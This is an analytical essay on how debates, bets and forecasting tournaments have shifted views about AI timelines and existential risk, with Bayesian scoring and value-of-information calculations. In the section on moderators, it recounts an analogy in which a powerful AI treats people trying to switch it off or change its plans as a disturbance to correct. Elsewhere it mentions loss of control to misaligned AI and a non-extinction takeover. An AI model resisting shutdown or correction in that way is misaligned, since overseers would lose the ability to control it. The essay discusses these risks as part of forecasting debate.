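In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes one of OpenAI's researchers as saying that its model worked under the same rules as human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. Neither model solved the hardest problem, so the feat he had given a 4% chance didn't happen that year.

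An observer can score the two forecasters with Bayes' rule. The odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view after the result equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that each man gave to what happened:

new odds = old odds × (0.16 / 0.08) = old odds × 2

Without a gold medal, the multiplier would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91. The table shows the effect on observers who start with different degrees of trust in Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's.

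| Trust in Yudkowsky's view before | After a gold medal | If no gold medal by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

Christiano promised Yudkowsky one bit of evidence, a doubling of the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, if AI succeeded. If AI had failed, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because both of them expected it to fail. His research into past problems limited his loss by leading him to raise his estimate from 4%. If he had stayed at 4%, the odds would have quadrupled, and an observer who started at 50% would have ended at 80%.

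But the calculation treats each number as the exact prediction of a whole theory of AI, and neither was. One reader thought a multiplier of 1.05 was more sensible than two. With 1.05, an observer would move from 50% to only about 51%. A second reader pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thought with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had also warned in advance that the bet would provide little evidence about deep facts about intelligence, or about whether progress is smooth in areas where many people are working, since few people had worked on theorem proving.

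The comparison also depends on the opponent. Another reader put the chance of a gold medal at 30%, based only on an intuition that the task was easier than people thought, and outscored Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky outscored Christiano. Someone else thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Yudkowsky's win may therefore show mainly that Christiano was unusually pessimistic about machines doing mathematics, although many tournament forecasters also underestimated them.

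Christiano had expected an AI win to suggest that engineering effort, rather than the steady scaling of machine learning, would limit how fast AI advanced. But OpenAI's researcher credited a general approach instead of one built for the task, which arguably fits Christiano's picture of existing technology getting steadily better, though he lost the bet. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, so the medal revealed little new ability. When the market resolved, one reader who had followed the bet admitted to having lost track of the theories behind it.

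Despite these faults, the bet is the best evidence in the 2021 conversations that long dialogue can produce something testable. Each side gave a number, and both could recognize the result. But it was only one bet, and Christiano had wanted a larger set. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will be built within a year, if nobody slows down. He had planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 only to about 40% if he lost the bet, so its outcome can explain at most a small part of the large change in his views.

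### The premises behind podcast interviews

Conversations between the camps rarely leave such a clear record, but researchers can look for the disagreements afterward. Koçak, Puranam and Truong did this in *Why They Disagree*, using episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two AI models independently broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and their premises, and a third combined the results. The system sorted the premises into five types, then compared optimists with pessimists, most of whom had never debated each other.

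The table gives examples from the arguments of Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people can't control superintelligence indefinitely. The percentages cover all the arguments about existential risk. A root disagreement is one that would remain if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
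| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (Yampolskiy) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Forecast | People's AI assistants will be at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them (LeCun) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Causal | Those assistants will block manipulation as spam filters block junk mail (LeCun) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Evaluative, including moral | Human extinction is unacceptable (both) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
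| Definitional | Permanent control of superintelligence would be a "perpetual safety machine" (Yampolskiy) | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Speakers cited facts more often than any other kind of premise, but disagreed about them only half as often as facts' share of the premises would suggest. They disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and settling that would resolve four of their other disagreements. They also disagreed about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether people's history of finding defenses against new technology applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

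Christiano and Yudkowsky had also argued about whether AI progress would be gradual, which is the best reason to think their exchange bears on disputes between the camps. Someone who expects engineers to have time to fix each problem, and therefore doubts that AI is dangerous, is relying on a forecast that worried researchers dispute among themselves.

The same method gave a different result for arguments about AI companions, where values and definitions seemed to matter more because people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine could count as real human connection. Only about a quarter of the opposing conclusions about companions actually contradicted each other, compared with 82% of those about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists about extinction are therefore mostly disputing the same question, even if they never meet.

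The study's obvious weakness is its treatment of unstated premises, which appeared in the arguments for 76% of conclusions. The models filled these in on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, so they may have supplied a sensible premise that the speaker didn't hold. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. But they were checking the extraction, and it is harder to judge whether two people who never spoke to each other really disagree. In a real conversation, LeCun might have explained one of his premises in a way that Yampolskiy accepted.

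### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo talked for well over an hour on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on November 27, 2026. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is known for expecting AI to transform the economy much later than Kokotajlo does. Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much more than he thought they would (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

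Patel began by saying Kokotajlo believed AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying he thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially, which is a different claim from everyone probably being dead by then.

Erdil said the main disagreement was about whether there would be a software-only singularity, meaning recursive self-improvement on a fixed supply of computing power and data, fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. He thought the evidence was too weak for much confidence in this, and gave it "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as needing huge amounts of data would then quickly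 disappear.

Patel's written summary gives Erdil's figure as around 20% and sets the deadline before 2029, nearly a year earlier than three years after the conversation. Either version makes a useful test. The odds should shift toward Kokotajlo by a factor of at least 2.5 to 5 if the explosion comes, and toward Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1.8 if it doesn't. These shifts are comparable to those from the Olympiad bet, but this test concerns the central dispute.

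Both men thought the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that even Erdil's was high enough for society to need a serious plan. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it might need a global treaty on superintelligence. They disagreed more about how future AI would treat people, and about whether it is reassuring that current systems mostly seem nice. Erdil also made some checkable predictions for 2027, including that AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

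### How Erdil's view changed

Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. A chapter of his 2025 episode on Patel's podcast was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". In a four-hour conversation with his former colleague Matthew Barnett that year, he expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. These forecasts measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly, but he seems to have brought his expectations forward by well over a decade in less than two years.

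Kokotajlo and Erdil had also compared forecasts in 2023, in a dialogue with Cotra called *AI Timelines*. Asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely, Kokotajlo gave a median of four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Kokotajlo's answer pointed to 2027, and he still expects decisive events that year, so the gap between him and Erdil has narrowed mostly because Erdil shortened his forecast.

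Nothing Erdil told Patel about his forecast shows that those hours of conversation shortened his timelines. Asked why he thought extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon, Erdil explained where he still disagreed with Kokotajlo and Christiano, not why his own timelines had shortened. AI improved enormously between his conversations, and he changed jobs more than once, so either could have contributed. Patel also shortened his timelines that autumn, after both debating people and watching AI's progress, and it is just as hard to tell which caused the change.

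### What a moderator adds

A moderator can notice when people are arguing about something that matters less than they think. Soares did this after the first 90 minutes, when he proposed a crux and asked Ngo and Yudkowsky not to get sidetracked by answering him. He had also asked for some clarification of Ngo's summary before they took a break. These interventions were small, but nobody made them in the Facebook thread until Bengio took on the moderator's role.

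Soares wasn't neutral, however. He worked with Yudkowsky, shared his main concerns, and helped explain his side. In one analogy, he compared a powerful AI to a laser that must hit a distant target through fog and past mirrors. The laser has to correct for anything that knocks the beam off course, and the AI would likewise treat people trying to switch it off or change its plans as another disturbance to correct for. The analogy makes Yudkowsky's argument much clearer. Ngo had no such help from a moderator, and a skeptic might have resented facing two opponents.

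Patel was most useful when he put Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities for the same event side by side and asked each man to explain the difference. He also spent about 15 minutes on their predictions for 2027. A moderator who only keeps the conversation pleasant might do neither. But Christiano and Yudkowsky reached their numbers because they both wanted a bet, and Christiano wrote up the terms himself, which suggests that participants who want to make testable predictions may need little moderation.

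### Whether length helps

The extra time let Christiano look at old Olympiad problems before settling on a number, and he doubled his estimate as a result. On a stage he would have had to defend his initial figure of less than 4%. Ngo and Yudkowsky also had time to work out what "shallow" meant.

After a certain point, though, extra hours can bring new subjects instead of more progress on the old one. Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* notes that the second session between Ngo and Yudkowsky jumped between many topics, including how people ought to reason. Even in Patel's much shorter episode, the chapter on whether superintelligence will arrive by 2029 lasts less than five minutes, although both guests treated that question as their main disagreement. The episode then moves on to a possible pause, China and other subjects.

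Few people will read or hear the whole of a very long dialogue, so most depend on summaries. Anticipating this, Yudkowsky asked readers not to report any reply of his as his "main" idea, because he tailored his arguments to the person he was talking to. He put the request at the top of the transcript after requests placed further down had failed. The person who posted a summary of Erdil's conversation with Barnett admitted to not having listened to the original and couldn't vouch for the summary's accuracy.

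### Agreement and hidden premises

Long dialogues seldom end in agreement, which is a fair criticism of the format. Yudkowsky opened his first session with Ngo by hoping, perhaps not very seriously, that they could resolve the difficulty of alignment that day. The series ran for months, and Shah and Yudkowsky began the final conversation with competing summaries of what Yudkowsky and Ngo had said. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on a good deal by the end, but they had already agreed on much of it at the start.

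Defenders reply that dialogue brings out premises people would otherwise leave unstated. That would be valuable, because in the podcast study about a third of the causal premises in the interviews were implicit, and causal claims were the largest source of disagreement about existential risk. But a long conversation doesn't automatically bring these premises out, since they stayed unstated even though the host had plenty of time to ask about them. An opponent has more reason to look for them than a sympathetic interviewer does. Ngo's persistent questions showed how much of Yudkowsky's pessimism depended on the need for a pivotal act, and Erdil and Kokotajlo traced most of their disagreement to one feedback loop.

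The reply is stronger when people can check the premise. Erdil and Kokotajlo will learn a lot about theirs by 2029. Ngo's crux, whether people could safely use AI to solve alignment, matters at least as much but is far harder to test. Yudkowsky expects the fatal mistakes to come with stronger systems, so success with weaker ones wouldn't satisfy him.

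## Forecasting tournaments and what later events showed

The Olympiad bet compared two people's forecasts on one question. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts on dozens of questions from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts and paid them to persuade one another. Most of the experts specialized in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. The tournament ran from June to October, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

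### How the tournament worked

Everyone first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams to discuss the questions and revise their answers. In the third stage, they merged the teams so that each had members of both groups. In the last stage, each team could look at the other teams' forecasts and revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage and produced more than five million words.

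Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its rewards in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). For short-range questions, the organizers set money aside to pay accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. A bonus in 2100 would be too distant to motivate anyone, so for long-range questions they paid people for correctly predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They also asked for each person's own estimate without paying for it, and their headline figures come mainly from those estimates. To encourage good arguments, they gave cash prizes to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful.

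Some evidence supports paying people to predict other people's answers. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well on checkable questions as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. Paying for these predictions also gives participants a reason to understand the other side, which a stage debate doesn't.

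### How little the groups moved

By the end, the AI experts were still far more worried about AI than the superforecasters were.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

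The forecasts of extinction from AI converged somewhat. The experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, which cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, and from a factor of 12 to a factor of eight. But the superforecasters moved away from the experts, so if persuasion caused the convergence, only the experts were persuaded. Karger put little weight on the result and thought that news of growing attention to AI safety might explain the experts' drop. Also, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

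Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and that the prospect of an embarrassing result restrained them less on questions about the distant future. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk. The overestimates suggest that these participants misunderstood the other side. The difference between their long-range and short-range forecasts can be explained without assuming bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses people has no reason to expect anything unusual in the next two years.

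It is also unclear how much such small probabilities mean. When the researchers asked members of the public about extinction from AI, the median answer was 2%, between those of the experts and the superforecasters. They then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their known probabilities, and the median fell to one in 30 million. That is a drop by a factor of about 600,000, far larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters. In a follow-up, several people picked the lowest number on the list. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less suggestible, but the researchers hadn't tested this by the time of Karger's interview.

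### Complaints from the participants

Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, after which neither would make further progress.

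One participant recalled a teammate who thought humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world, and said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

A superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most thought the discussions had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. Many other superforecasters assumed that recent progress in AI was another round of hype, and this participant couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why that might be wrong. The participant had more success with one teammate, who thought it was a great mystery how a machine could understand cause and effect, but became more open to the idea after the participant recommended the work of the computer scientist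 Judea Pearl. This obstacle was small and specific enough to remove, but the teammate probably had others that never came up.

The format made such obstacles hard to find. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, and said most other people's notes looked hasty. Another said they had often changed their mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls throughout the tournament. Karger said he would ask fewer questions next time and give the disagreements more structure. The institute did much of this in its 2023 project, but the medians barely moved there either.

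### Who was right about the near future

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. However, both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes. The first three rows are standard tests of language models.

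| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Math Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The superforecasters were even more doubtful about the Olympiad than Christiano had been before his bet with Yudkowsky, and the experts' estimate was close to his revised figure.

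An observer could treat each ratio as evidence, as with that bet, but the four results were not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and this one surprise probably accounts for most of each result. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives odds of about 65 to one in favor of trusting the experts on AI progress, therefore overstates the evidence. The evidence is closer to a single ratio between two and four, which should count for something but not overwhelm an observer's other reasons for trusting either group.

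The climate questions give another reason for caution. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and this time the experts were further off. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So the experts' success on AI could come partly from a general tendency to expect quick progress in their own field, an expectation that happened to be right for AI.

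Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Good scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that a person can foresee sudden change, which is the main subject of the argument about AI risk.

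### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The researchers had hoped to use people's accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose long-range views to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Karger had predicted a muddled result in 2024. He had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found that their short-range forecasts were very similar. If both groups make the same predictions about 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which group is right about 2100, so the result would probably have been close to zero whichever was right.

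Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk were much closer on what AI would be able to do than on what effects it would have. The median expert expected an advanced AI system meeting a long list of requirements by 2046, and the median superforecaster by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The benchmark results provide evidence about AI's capabilities but little evidence about its economic effects.

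The scoring weakens one skeptical argument, that people should defer to superforecasters about AI because of their excellent record on elections and wars. Their accuracy on those subjects didn't extend to forecasting the speed of AI progress. The experts could still be wrong about extinction, since a person can be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about whether people can control it. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

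Other evidence also suggests that people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too low, although critics at the time accused him of believing the companies' hype.

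### A panel that answers again and again

The tournament involved four months of argument, and half its experts dropped out. The Forecasting Research Institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), requires less of participants at a time. Launched in November 2025, it surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly every month for three years (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

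Some of its first results already look dated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. AI solved two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, within about a year. The experts also disagreed a lot. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

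According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported one of its survey results misleadingly. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description as the best match. It presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then corrected this after readers objected. A scenario's probability can differ from the share of panelists expected to choose it, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

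In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panelists use a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, along with the public's.

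| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half in nine months, mostly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. On some questions, they now expect AI milestones sooner than the experts do. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expected that by 2028 AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the experts expected this by 2030.

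This is the best evidence that the two groups have drawn closer, but the scale measures how important AI will be, and a technology can be extremely important without being dangerous. Almost 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts. The panel's members and the definition of advanced AI also differ from those in 2022. The groups' estimates of extinction risk could still be as far apart as before.

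### The revisions of November 2026

凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes an 11-week study in autumn 2026 of how fast Anthropic was making progress. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, at about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup.

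The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, turned this into an estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own development. The arithmetic is roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. If the true overall speedup was 1.5, the same calculation gives 1.4.

On November 10, the group published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. The term means an AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it, even if the company could hire the best researchers in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the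 superhuman researcher soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

They name METR's study as the biggest reason. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, a speedup of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. A result that surprising is a reason to doubt the model, and they looked for what was wrong with it but reached no firm conclusion. They also extended several trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most of these pointed to 2027 or 2028.

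The same group had earlier found that events were moving more slowly than in its scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Because the group published numbers each time, readers can see when its views changed and by how much.

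Others shortened their forecasts. Patel had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he wrote that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The same month, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and points to AI speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

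Patel's revision doesn't independently confirm the AI Futures Project's, because he also cites METR's study, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped him research and write his essay. METR claims that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the speedup, but it removed the evidence for this from its public report, so outsiders can't check one of the most important steps in its argument. METR also calls the 80% figure a guess.

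### Whether progress persuaded people more than argument did

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments with experts, with prizes for being persuasive, but their views hardly moved toward the experts'. In the nine months before spring 2026, superforecasters on the panel mainly answered surveys while AI improved quickly, and their views moved a good deal closer to the experts'. This rough comparison suggests that watching AI improve changed superforecasters' views more than debating it did. But the questions were different, and it is probably easier to change someone's mind about AI's importance than about human extinction. The panelists were also free to read and argue about AI between surveys.

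The AI Futures Project's revision fits the same pattern, since its members had been hearing the arguments for years and changed their forecasts when new measurements came in. They were already worried, though, and their new dates are further than their old ones from the panel's 2047 and 2050, so new evidence can widen a disagreement as well as narrow it. The panel answered in the spring, before METR's study, and its members may have changed their forecasts since.

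Patel's case is less clear, because he credits debates with other people as well as AI progress for changing his mind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that AI models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. He still believes this, and thinks it "totally wrong" that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But after watching AI advance rapidly in fields where a computer can check the answer, he concluded that it could soon advance as rapidly in AI research and then make up for its other weaknesses. The progress was evidence, but he also needed an argument to get from there to superintelligence.

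Erdil debated Kokotajlo three weeks after METR published its study, and his median estimate for full automation was still 2040. People who already believed that faster AI research would lead to superintelligence had much more reason to change their dates than people who doubted it. Argument may therefore matter most before the evidence arrives, when debaters can settle what it would mean.

All three November revisions concern when advanced AI will arrive, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, although the AI Futures Project thinks companies are not on track to align such systems and wants development to pause or slow down. Someone skeptical of catastrophic risk could accept the new dates without changing their mind about the risk. When the 2022 organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the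 chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose more than fourfold, but only to 1%. The AI experts' median was 3% without that assumption.

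## Joint searches for cruxes and how much each crux is worth

If argument matters most before the evidence arrives, the camps could benefit from deciding in advance what different outcomes would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute asked eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants to do this in April and May 2023. Karger and colleagues had found that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in the institute's 2022 tournament. This time the institute wanted the two sides to search together for cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030.

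Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The camps might not have engaged with each other's arguments enough to understand them. They might expect different events by 2030, or agree about 2030 but expect different things in the longer run. Or they might disagree about matters far beyond AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Eight weeks of work

The researchers chose skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they looked for people they expected to put the risk above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Before the project began, the skeptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky and other material recommended by the foundation's staff. Most of them also attended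 three one-hour sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

The institute paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, the most the institute would pay for, while the median concerned participant worked 31. Moderators ran about 35 of the hour-long one-to-one calls between the camps.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned the best into the 33 ten-minute questions, about 11 every two weeks, and then rewrote the most promising as the four longer ones. For every question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers used those figures and each participant's existing forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

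### Who changed their minds

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the direction of their change depends on whether one uses the median or the average. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and nobody in that group raised their forecast.

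Three of the six concerned participants who moved cited the response of governments and the public to AI. One of these three had also started thinking more deeply about regulation, which their original reasoning had left out, possibly because of the project. A fourth had found evidence that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was less disastrous for other human species than they had believed. A fifth said the forum discussions and forecasting questions had made them take more seriously an AI takeover that doesn't immediately cause extinction. The sixth gave no reason. So at least one person moved because of the exchange, but for some of the others it is hard to tell how much was due to argument and how much to events.

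One skeptic raised their estimate of the danger from instrumental convergence after a discussion about it, but their overall risk estimate still ended at 2%, down from 3%. A debate can evidently make one argument more convincing to someone without raising their overall estimate.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published this line of research in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle of their 2024 report was "Exploring the Potential and Pitfalls of Adversarial Collaboration", while the article's subtitle mentions only the limits of adversarial collaboration.

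### Whether they understood each other

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Concerned participants described the skeptics' case well: extinction would take many unlikely steps, killing everyone is hard, and most arguments for the danger are theoretical. Skeptics could likewise give the concerned side's arguments that AI was improving quickly, that alignment is hard, and that developers have reasons to be careless.

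However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list. That argument was that humanity will survive only if many things go right, some of which seem unlikely. The skeptics' own list started with the opposite argument, that many things would have to go wrong.

Missing this argument matters because it can greatly change the risk estimate. Suppose five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, and each has an independent 50% chance. The risk is then about 3%. If five things must all go right for humanity to survive, with the same chances, the risk is about 97%. A skeptic could understand why alignment is hard and why companies might be careless, yet miss why a concerned participant thinks these problems add up to a high risk.

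Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group. Of the 11 concerned participants, six were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against a failure of understanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because although the participants plainly engaged with each other, being able to list someone's arguments doesn't guarantee understanding how they fit together.

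### How much a question is worth to one person

The researchers compared cruxes by their value of information (VOI), a measure of how much an answer would change someone's beliefs. VOI depends on how likely each answer is and how far it would shift those beliefs. As before, U is the catastrophe and C is a yes to the crux question.

The calculation starts with a standard way to measure the difference between two probabilities, p and q, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

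KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Forecasters are often scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. KL(p, q) is the average improvement in that score when a person replaces q with p, if p is correct. The value of information is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

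Take a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. These figures are consistent because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. With logarithms to base 10, the two KL terms are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127

This number is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues compared it with the most a question could be worth to that person, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone at 25%, that maximum is 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5.2% of it. The participant would still expect their estimate to move by 7.5 percentage points on average, up or down. A question can therefore be quite informative in everyday terms and still leave most of a person's uncertainty unresolved.

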